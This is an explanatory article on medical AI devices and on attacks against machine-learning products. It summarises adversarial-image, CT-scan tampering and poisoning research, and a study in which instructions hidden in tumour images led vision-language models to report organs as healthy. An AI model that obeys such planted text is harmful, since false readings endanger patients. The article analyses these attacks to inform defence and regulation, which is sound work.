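Few of the AI devices on the US market work without a clinician. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, cardiovascular medicine for 154 and neurology for 76. The FDA authorised 335 devices in 2025, up from 65 in 2018. Radiology's share of authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026).

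These figures don't show how many products hospitals use. An updated version of a device can appear as a separate entry, and Lee and Youn caution that authorisation does not mean a device is in use. The FDA's list also omits some devices, because the agency identifies them mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, as it explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

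The consequences of a wrong output depend on how the output is used. An autonomous product such as IDx-DR issues the result itself. A triage product sets the order in which cases are read, for example by moving a suspected stroke to the top of the radiologist's list. If it misses the stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan, but perhaps an hour later. A third kind gives a second opinion by marking possible tumours or suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor who is already looking at the image. The doctor can overrule a wrong output, but has to notice the error first.

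### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides some of the best evidence of what this software can add. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

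ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts the earlier results, a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers found. The final results cover interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, within two years of a mammogram that seemed clear:

| | Software and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
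| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, set out to show that the rate of interval cancers in the software group was no more than 20% higher than in the control group. It was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal but didn't prove that the software reduces interval cancers. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

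Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have caught anyway, or that would never have caused harm. Others may have been dangerous, and it will take longer follow-up to find out. Even on the most cautious interpretation, the radiologists did little more than half the work without evidence of worse results, which is valuable in a specialty that is short of staff.

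### Fooling the model but not the doctor

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested whether someone could deliberately make a model misread medical images. They used public images to train three models designed to resemble the best published ones. One detected diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of moles.

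One attack adjusted every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Another added a conspicuous patch that could go on any image. The researchers tried both with full knowledge of the model, and also as transfer attacks from a substitute:

| Share of images classified correctly | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, model known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
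| Invisible change, substitute model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, model known | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, substitute model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

A patch made from an ordinary medical image did much less damage, leaving accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. The model was therefore responding to the specially designed pattern and not just to part of the image being covered.

The transfer attacks were easier than a real one might be, because the substitutes had the same architecture as their targets. The researchers also did not attack a product in clinical use. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that many medical models start from the same few public networks, so an attacker may be able to guess the architecture. Medical images are also taken in standard positions and lighting, so an attacker has less variation to deal with than Sharif and colleagues did with their printed glasses.

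A radiologist who looked at one of the invisibly altered X-rays would see the same lungs as before, so a human reader is a safeguard against this attack if they form an independent opinion. An autonomous product has no such reader and might miss even the patch, which any doctor would notice, unless it checks for patches.

Later in 2019, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* tested attacks on the same three kinds of image. It found that medical models could be even easier to fool than models of everyday photographs, but that simple detectors could recognise the altered images very reliably. Such detectors could help a hospital that faces an off-the-shelf attack. However, an attacker who knows about the detector can design the change to fool both the model and the detector, as researchers have done with many published defences.

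Adversarial training reduced Magika's ordinary accuracy, and Finlayson and colleagues see an ethical problem in accepting such a loss in medicine. Judging by the MASAI figures, if hardening a screening product cut the share of cancers it helps find by three percentage points, a programme the size of MASAI would miss about 13 more cancers. The hardening would have to prevent quite a few attacks to justify that loss.

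### Adding and removing tumours

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered the medical scans themselves. They trained one neural network to draw lung tumours and another to replace tumours with healthy tissue. Their software cut a small cube out of a three-dimensional CT scan, filled it in to match the surrounding anatomy and put it back.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered some of them. The researchers gave the same scans to a model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition. These are the results for the 60 altered scans:

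| Alteration | Radiologists misled | Model misled |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 scans |
| All tumours removed | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 scans |

All three radiologists did well on the 20 unaltered scans. They thought a third of the patients with added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and the rest needed further tests or referral.

In a second trial, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still mistook added tumours for real ones about 60% to 70% of the time, and missed removed tumours about 90% of the time. They also called some real tumours fake. Warning doctors about tampering would therefore give little protection, and might lead them to doubt genuine cancers.

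The second radiologist recognised all ten tumours when the researchers used a cruder method that pasted in a ready-made image, so the neural networks did matter, at least in 2019. The study was small, covering three radiologists and one disease, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

As with the face swaps that defeat identity checks, a more accurate model would not have helped. A second radiologist would probably have made the same mistake. Protecting against this attack requires showing that the image is the one the scanner took.

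In a test at a working hospital, researchers connected a hidden device to the network and intercepted CT scans, which the hospital's image system didn't encrypt. The system's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said that encrypting this traffic wasn't common practice. A search found 1,849 medical image servers exposed to the internet. Encryption would make scans harder to alter in transit. A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal later changes, but not a patch stuck on the lens.

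### Instructions hidden in a scan

An attacker can target a model that accepts both text and images by writing a message in the image. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) tested four general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 594 attempts used medical images with visible tumours and added instructions to report that the organ was healthy. Some instructions were in the accompanying text and others in the image, including lettering too small or faint for a person to notice easily. All four models were susceptible, to different degrees.

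For this attack, the attacker needs no neural network of their own and no knowledge of the target's internals. It is less of a threat to a conventional tumour detector, which cannot follow written instructions. According to Mesko, no device on the FDA's list used generative AI in September 2026, so the study describes what could go wrong with chatbots that doctors consult informally, or with future products.

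Some of those products are close to market. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This status brings help with development and review but isn't permission to sell. All four models in the study have since been superseded, and newer ones may resist the same wording better. A hospital would be wise to test whether its own product does, and to remove any text the model doesn't need from images.

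### Who would pay for a wrong diagnosis?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that financial incentives make medicine unusually vulnerable to attack. They cite an estimate that fraud in US healthcare cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. US doctors usually earn more by doing more procedures, and one Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing over 3,000 unnecessary ones. If an insurer responded to such fraud by requiring a model to confirm every melanoma, a similar dermatologist could add invisible noise to pictures of borderline moles so that the model classified them as melanomas. An expert reviewing the pictures might not be able to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

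The attacks in the paper's other examples make patients look either sicker or healthier than they are. An eye surgeon might put a patch on the camera lens to get more patients referred. An insurer might alter images to avoid paying for operations, and a drug company could make tumours in a clinical trial appear to shrink. These attackers already handle the images, so they wouldn't have to break into any system.

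All of these examples are hypothetical, and most depend on a payment that follows from the model's answer. Such payments are still uncommon. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, cites a trade report that Medicare had set payment for only about ten AI devices by mid-2024. US insurers that cover autonomous retinal examinations pay regardless of the result, so a clinic could earn more by examining more people, without manipulating the results.

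Other frauds are much easier and don't require altering a scan. In upcoding, a provider bills for a more serious diagnosis or a more expensive treatment than the records support. Others bill for services or supplies they never provided. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice described a scheme that had allegedly used the stolen identities of more than a million people to claim $10.6 billion from Medicare, mainly for urinary catheters.

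Finlayson and colleagues explain why a fraudster might use an adversarial example instead of submitting another patient's picture. Retinas, chests and skin are distinctive enough for an insurer to notice that a picture belongs to somebody else or has appeared before, while an adversarial example keeps the right patient's anatomy. This is a good point, but it matters only once insurers routinely make those checks and simpler frauds stop working.

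Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on the software that decides what to reimburse. In a 2019 follow-up in *Science*, they gave more examples, in which different billing codes or synonyms in a patient's notes changed a model's output. Trouble seems more likely here, because people already try one combination of codes after another on claims software and get paid when one works.

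There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone using an adversarial example to corrupt a diagnosis in real care. This is only modestly reassuring, because a doctor who discovered a wrong reading would probably take it for an ordinary error. But eight years after the warning, people still seem to have less incentive to attack a diagnostic model than to falsify the insurance claim. Clinical trials may be an exception, since one result can be worth billions and a small group of people may control the images.

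Mirsky and colleagues list motives other than fraud, including sabotage, extortion and murder. An intruder could alter scans and then demand money to reveal which ones. The victim would be a patient, and the harm could be irreversible.

### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Medical models have failed on a large scale even when nobody attacked them. Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although few outsiders had published evaluations of it.

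Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
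|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Doctors had failed to give prompt antibiotics to only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, so in most of the other cases they learned little from the alert that they hadn't already acted on.

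Wong and colleagues also calculated the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63, partly because the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic disputed the findings and said hospitals needed to choose suitable thresholds.

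One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders them may already suspect an infection, so the model could raise its score after the doctor had noticed the problem. Kamran and colleagues examined this in 2024 using records of about 77,000 Michigan patients. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when they counted all scores from the hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

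Epic released a revised version in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis, dropped antibiotic orders as an input and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before use. Those changes address the main criticisms, and the Michigan results don't measure the new version's performance. Because of the local training, each hospital may now run a slightly different model, which makes a single national test less informative. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis test from another company, Prenosis, that includes a machine-learning component. Epic's original model had gone into use without FDA review.

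### New hospitals and poor photographs

Differences between hospitals can affect a model even when the test is as standardised as a chest X-ray. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.80 on other images from that hospital, 0.76 on images from Indiana University and 0.72 on images from the National Institutes of Health. A similar network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, the model could raise its apparent accuracy by learning to recognise that hospital's X-rays, much as the Android malware detector had relied on the address of Google's store.

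When Google's researchers took a retinal screening model to clinics in Thailand, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade (Beede et al., 2020). Some nurses had to take the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. Patients without a usable image were told to see a specialist, which could mean a day off work for someone whose eyes were fine. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, trained operators obtained usable photographs from 96.1% of participants.

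Refusing to grade a bad photograph is safer than guessing. But if the software refuses to grade photographs from a fifth of a clinic's patients, the clinic benefits much less from it than you would expect from its published accuracy.

### When doctors follow a wrong reading

A human check is less reliable if the software influences the person doing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

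| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. They might be more careful with real patients, or less careful if they were near the end of a long list of cases and the software had been right all week.

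A doctor who also reads the image provides a defence against invisible changes to it, because the doctor's eyes and the model may fail in different ways. Seeing the model's answer first weakens this defence, because the two checks are no longer independent. A hospital could ask radiologists to record an opinion before they see the software's, though this would lose some of the time the software was meant to save.

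Doctors who use AI may also become less skilled at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could account for some of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital whose software fails or goes offline may not return to its old standard of care at once.

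### What the FDA reviews before sale

Most medical AI reaches the US market through 510(k), a process in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 entries took this route. Another 40 were new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, like IDx-DR in 2018, and 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding review.

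A 510(k) application may include tests of accuracy but doesn't normally need a new clinical trial. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a search for further evidence on 1,357 devices. The researchers linked only 34 to registered prospective trials, and found only three that had been evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials. The search may have missed studies that FDA summaries didn't mention, but probably too few to change the overall finding. Accuracy may be enough evidence for a tool that measures the volume of a heart chamber, but it isn't enough for a product that decides whom a doctor examines.

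*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 devices, about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. IntuitionLabs cites a similar rate, 5.8% of 691 devices, and attributes most of those recalls to software defects.

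A recall here often means a software update or a warning, not a product's removal from hospitals. The recall rates are also minimums, because someone has to notice and report a fault before a recall can happen. A doctor who disagrees with one reading has little reason to suspect that the device is faulty wherever it is used.

### Updating an authorised model

Until recently, a company that retrained its model might have needed a new FDA review before releasing the updated version. It can now include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan states which changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. According to IntuitionLabs, the agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and 30 of the 295 AI devices in one count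 of 2025 clearances had such a plan.

Such a plan could let a company respond faster when a hospital's new scanner reduces the model's accuracy, or when a researcher finds an attack. It also makes the origin of the new training data more important, since corrupted data could affect the model at each update.

Generative products fit this system poorly because they accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to the same one. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper about them. The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It also considers testing products somewhat as medical boards test doctors, first examining their knowledge and safety and then gathering evidence from clinical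 use. More controversially, it asks whether it should accept greater uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). Because there is so little evidence on outcomes for the devices already on sale, this approach would depend on the monitoring being enforced.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has run a small pilot called the AI Airlock since 2024. It lets selected companies work through difficult questions with the regulator before their products reach general use. The first group included software that drafts radiology reports, and the topics included invented statements in generated text and how to monitor a model after release. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and the few companies that volunteered may not be typical of the market.

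### Must anyone test for attacks?

US rules do not specifically require adversarial testing of medical models. Since March 2023, makers of new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have been required by law to show how they will find and fix security flaws. They must also provide updates and a list of the device's software components. In its guidance, the FDA asks for an analysis of likely threats and for security tests, including attempts to break in.

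Those duties could cover many of the weaknesses Mirsky and colleagues exploited, such as unencrypted scans. They offer less protection against an image that arrives through the proper channel with a few altered pixels. The FDA would expect the maker to show how the product handles such images if the maker's threat analysis includes them; otherwise, a reviewer has to notice the omission.

In January 2025 the FDA went further in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which names evasion and data poisoning among the threats to consider. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* outlines the draft's approach to the devices' whole life cycle. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, although companies rarely ignore it. The EU AI Act's robustness duties for high-risk systems also mention both kinds of attack.

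The test should depend on the product's role. A test of an autonomous retinal reader should include altered files, a patch on the lens and photographs taken by an untrained operator, because no clinician will look at the image before the patient goes home. A test of a product that gives second opinions should include the doctors and measure how often they reject its answer when an attack has made it wrong.

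## Whether attackers target the model or the product around it

Someone who wants a false diagnosis can alter the scan that the model reads, but it may be easier to alter the patient's record or the bill. Attackers have a similar choice with most products, and researchers have argued since about 2018 over how often real attackers target the model. If they rarely do, companies could get more protection by spending money to secure the rest of the product than by hardening the model.

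### Who needs an invisible change?

By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted well over fifty papers proposing defences against small changes to a model's input. Many of these papers were presented as security research, so the group looked for a real attacker who would have to keep the change invisible, but couldn't find a convincing example.

Someone who wants to make a self-driving car crash can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, unlike the common example of altering the sign so subtly that only the car would misread it. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows signs over. Similarly, an impostor who has to get past both a camera and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses, which might fool only the camera.

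Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable change could help an attacker by delaying discovery or making the attack easier to deny. Finlayson and colleagues described a hypothetical dermatologist who has to satisfy both an insurer's model and its human reviewers, which comes close to the kind of attacker Gilmer's group was looking for. Gilmer's group objected to the attacks researchers chose to study. Spammers and malware authors were already evading detectors without needing their messages and files to resemble an original.

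### Nine thousand uncertain web pages

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looks for evidence of what attackers do in practice. Its title refers to attacks that use gradient descent. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident involving an adversarial example.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* examines data that a security company provided from a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages received scores so close to the threshold that human experts had to review them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found that the criminals had used tricks that were decades old. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

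This sample is seriously limited because it contains only pages with uncertain scores. An attacker who can follow the gradient would normally keep changing a page until the detector scored it as clearly harmless, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDFs, and such a page would never have reached the experts. The 9,000 pages show that crude tricks still cause trouble for a modern detector, but attackers may also have used better ones that this sample would miss.

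Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's layered spam detection. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many test messages. Every layer combines models with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell what triggered it.

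Suppose a product has four independent layers, and each lets through 30% of spam. Together they let through 0.8%. A spammer who completely defeats the model in one layer raises that to only 2.7%. Real layers are rarely this independent. For example, a single face swap can defeat both a face matcher and a liveness test.

### A contest between phishing experts

The third case study was a 2021 evasion contest. According to *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), an account by the organiser, CUJO AI, nine participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages got past seven detectors but looked the same in a browser. Participants earned a point each time a page got past a detector, and the number of queries decided ties.

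| Place | Points out of 70 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

The winners, a team from Kaspersky, encoded each phishing page and mixed in text from the Bible to make the characters look more natural. The third-placed participant hid the phishing pages in a copy of Adobe's homepage after finding that the homepage could get past all seven detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that both relied only on their expertise. The winners needed 32 queries per page to defeat seven detectors. Montaruli and colleagues' software used about 30 per page against a single detector, though the detectors were different.

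Counting queries doesn't account for the time participants spent. The winners submitted last, and the third-placed participant submitted first. A criminal with little time might prefer the faster method even if it took twice as many queries.

The contest shows that skilled people can evade a detector without gradients. It is weaker evidence about whether they would use gradients if they could, because participants couldn't see inside the detectors and the rules rewarded making few queries.

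Academic research has paid little attention to the money and effort that attacks require. Apruzzese and colleagues checked 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. In their slides, the researchers say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

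### How much access outsiders have

Companies haven't treated model attacks as urgent. In a 2020 study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to build robust models, which are hard to mislead deliberately. Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite this result in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* to support their view that most companies have better ways to spend their money. But the companies may have misjudged the risk.

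Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do to their systems. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, in which an outsider can both obtain the model and submit inputs to it. Black-box evasion was possible for 34.6%. The researchers also compared the number of queries that each system allows with the number that 11 published attacks need:

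| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few companies set a limit in that range. An attack that takes 1,000 queries would be possible against roughly a quarter of these systems, mainly because many have no query limit.

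Poisoning research seems further from practice. In 13 of 16 papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data. But 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Some of these respondents' companies still collect data from public sources, so an attacker might be able to corrupt the data before the companies collect it.

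These answers cover only the access that respondents knew about. For example, a company may think outsiders can't query its fraud model, but a criminal can learn something about the model from a declined card. White-box access may also be more common in effect than 4.1%, because nearly half of respondents adapt someone else's model, and an attacker may be able to get the original. Only 4.8% of the respondents' companies were in finance or insurance, so the survey is weak evidence about banks.

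### When robustness costs more than it saves

Raff and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, treat robustness as a purchase that may not pay for itself. A robust model takes far more computing power to train and usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. A successful attack costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. Leaving out training costs, the two models are equally good when

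$$(1-p)(1-A)+rp=(1-A+z)(1-p+rp)$$

The left side is the average cost of the ordinary model's errors, and the right side is the average cost of the robust model's errors. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{rpA}{1-p+rp}$$

For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the formula gives these limits:

| Cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary error | Loss worth accepting if 1 input in 100 is an attack | If 1 in 10,000 is an attack |
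|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 percentage points | 0.01 points |
| 10 times | 8.7 points | 0.09 points |
| 100 times | 48 points | 0.94 points |

Raff and colleagues consider a case where 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same. A robust model would then need an accuracy of at least 94.05%, which leaves little room for any loss of accuracy. They conclude that most companies should prefer the more accurate model.

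The conclusion looks much weaker in the bottom row. A missed phishing message can cost a company thousands of times as much as a misfiled newsletter, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. The share of attacks can also rise, because an attacker who succeeds will probably repeat the attack, and others may copy him.

Companies can estimate $p$ by having reviewers check a random sample of the model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If the reviewers check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, $p$ is probably below 0.1%. But this works only if they can recognise an attack, and the radiologists who examined altered CT scans mostly couldn't.

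Raff and colleagues would rather protect the product in ways other than making the model robust, such as requiring users to register with a credit card, adding rules that are hard to get around, or retraining the model often so that attacks stop working sooner. They reviewed eight published cases and found robust models most useful when thieves have already stolen the company's data or code, or when customers can take the product apart, as they could with Cylance. They also advise governments, banks and model suppliers to take robustness seriously. These exceptions cover a large part of the market for fraud and malware detection.

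They are less convincing on poisoning, which they consider unrealistic for outsiders without full knowledge of the system. They argue partly that an attacker who has to change a lot of data could probably use the time better. But spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter just by clicking "not spam".

### Reasons to distrust a quiet record

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, takes nearly the opposite view. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) states that, to FAR.AI's knowledge, no machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem has ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It adds that any defence researchers have not broken is one that nobody has yet tried hard to break.

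*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. Many of the defences had only made the gradient hard to calculate, so other methods could still find inputs that fooled the model.

Greater ability doesn't necessarily protect a model from attack. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and their program won 97% of its games, even though KataGo's whole purpose is to beat its opponents.

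FAR.AI's claim is hard to disprove, since anyone can say that a surviving defence hasn't faced a serious attack. The claim is also only about models, and a product with a weak model can still take too much effort to attack. But serious attacks on Cylance and on Gmail's file-type model both succeeded, so neither is a counterexample.

Incident records could easily miss successful attacks, because the product records them as harmless. If criminals carried out 100 such attacks in a year, and investigators recognised and reported each one with a probability of 1%, there would be a 37% chance of no reports, so an empty record would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey of theirs in which practitioners reported cases of evasion and poisoning, so the record isn't quite empty.

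The same problem affects research on phishing. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. It includes only messages that recipients noticed and reported, so those that fooled both the software and the recipient are missing.

Investigators who find an altered file may be unable to tell how the attacker made it. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, without using gradients. For a defender, the effort an attack takes matters more than whether it used them. *SpacePhish Description and Resources* describes easy alterations to phishing pages, made with almost no knowledge of the detector. These reduced detection slightly on average, but sometimes cut the confidence of the contest's detectors by more than half. Much larger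 effects required access to the detector's internals.

The two sides have moved closer on some points. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) calls white-box attacks on network intrusion detectors highly unrealistic, because outsiders can't see or query these systems, but still uses such attacks as a worst-case test. Across about 2,200 experiments, networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were generally harder to fool. A simple model resisted the attacks better than deeper models trained on adversarial examples, and it still detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly.

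If that result holds for other products, robustness may involve a much smaller trade-off than Raff and colleagues assume. But the result comes from one dataset, and the simulated attackers could change the model's input features directly. A real attacker would have to produce working network traffic with those features.

### What a model attack has to beat

An attacker who can choose between methods will normally take the cheapest. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, each success costs $c/s$ on average. The cost $c$ should include what the attacker loses when an attempt fails, such as a stolen card that the bank then cancels.

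An attack on a model may also need development, for example to build a substitute. Let $F$ be the development cost and $N$ the number of successes before the defender fixes the weakness. If an attempt by another method costs $c'$ and succeeds with probability $s'$, the model attack is cheaper when

$$\frac{F}{N}+\frac{c}{s}<\frac{c'}{s'}$$

Raff and colleagues point to packing (compressing or encrypting a file) as an easier way than adversarial machine learning to get malware past antivirus software. Researchers rarely publish costs, so the prices in this example are invented. If a criminal pays $50 to have a file packed and this works one time in four, each success costs $200 on average.

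The alternative is an attack on the model, at $1 per attempt after development. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those who knew everything. The example uses those two rates:

| Situation | Development cost | Success rate | Successes needed to beat packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private model, few queries | $20,000 | 33% | 102 |
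| Private model, unlimited free queries | $8,000 | 90% | 41 |
| Published model | $5,000 | 100% | 26 |
| Private model, AI does 90% of the development | $2,000 | 33% | 11 |
| Published model, AI does 90% of the development | $500 | 100% | 3 |

To be worthwhile, an attack on a private model has to work about a hundred times before the vendor responds. That might suit a gang that sends malware to thousands of companies, but not someone with a single target. If the vendor publishes the model, as Google did with Magika, the attacker doesn't need a substitute model. Free queries also help because the attacker can test a file before using it.

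Cheap AI labour has the largest effect in the table, but the table assumes the price of packing stays the same. If AI also cut that price from $50 to $5, each success by packing would cost $20, and an AI-assisted attack on a private model would need 118 successes, more than in the original case. Cheaper labour therefore makes model attacks more attractive only if it cuts their cost by more than it cuts the cost of the alternatives.

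AI could lead attackers to target the model more often in some cases, because most of the cost of a model attack is expert work. CUJO AI's own testers concluded that a full score in the contest would take a few days of intense effort, which an AI agent could reduce considerably. A fraudster who depends on stolen accounts or people willing to launder money still has to pay for them. But AI also makes deception cheaper, for example by automating targeted phishing emails. It is unclear whether the cost of model attacks or of deception is falling faster, and the answer probably differs between products.

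### How strong the evidence is for each product

Evidence that criminals have used an attack is stronger than a researcher's demonstration on a live product, which in turn is stronger than a laboratory experiment. The six kinds of product differ widely:

| Product | Strongest evidence | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud detection | Laboratory | Simulated frauds evaded detectors trained on real bank data |
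| Spam and phishing filters | Observed in use | Spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter with false reports |
| Recommendation systems | Observed in use | Fake accounts supplied plays, comments and reviews |
| Malware detection | Live product | Researchers got altered malware past Cylance |
| Remote identity verification | Observed in use | Criminals fed prepared videos into a tax authority's face check |
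| Analysis of medical tests | Laboratory | Altered images misled models and radiologists |

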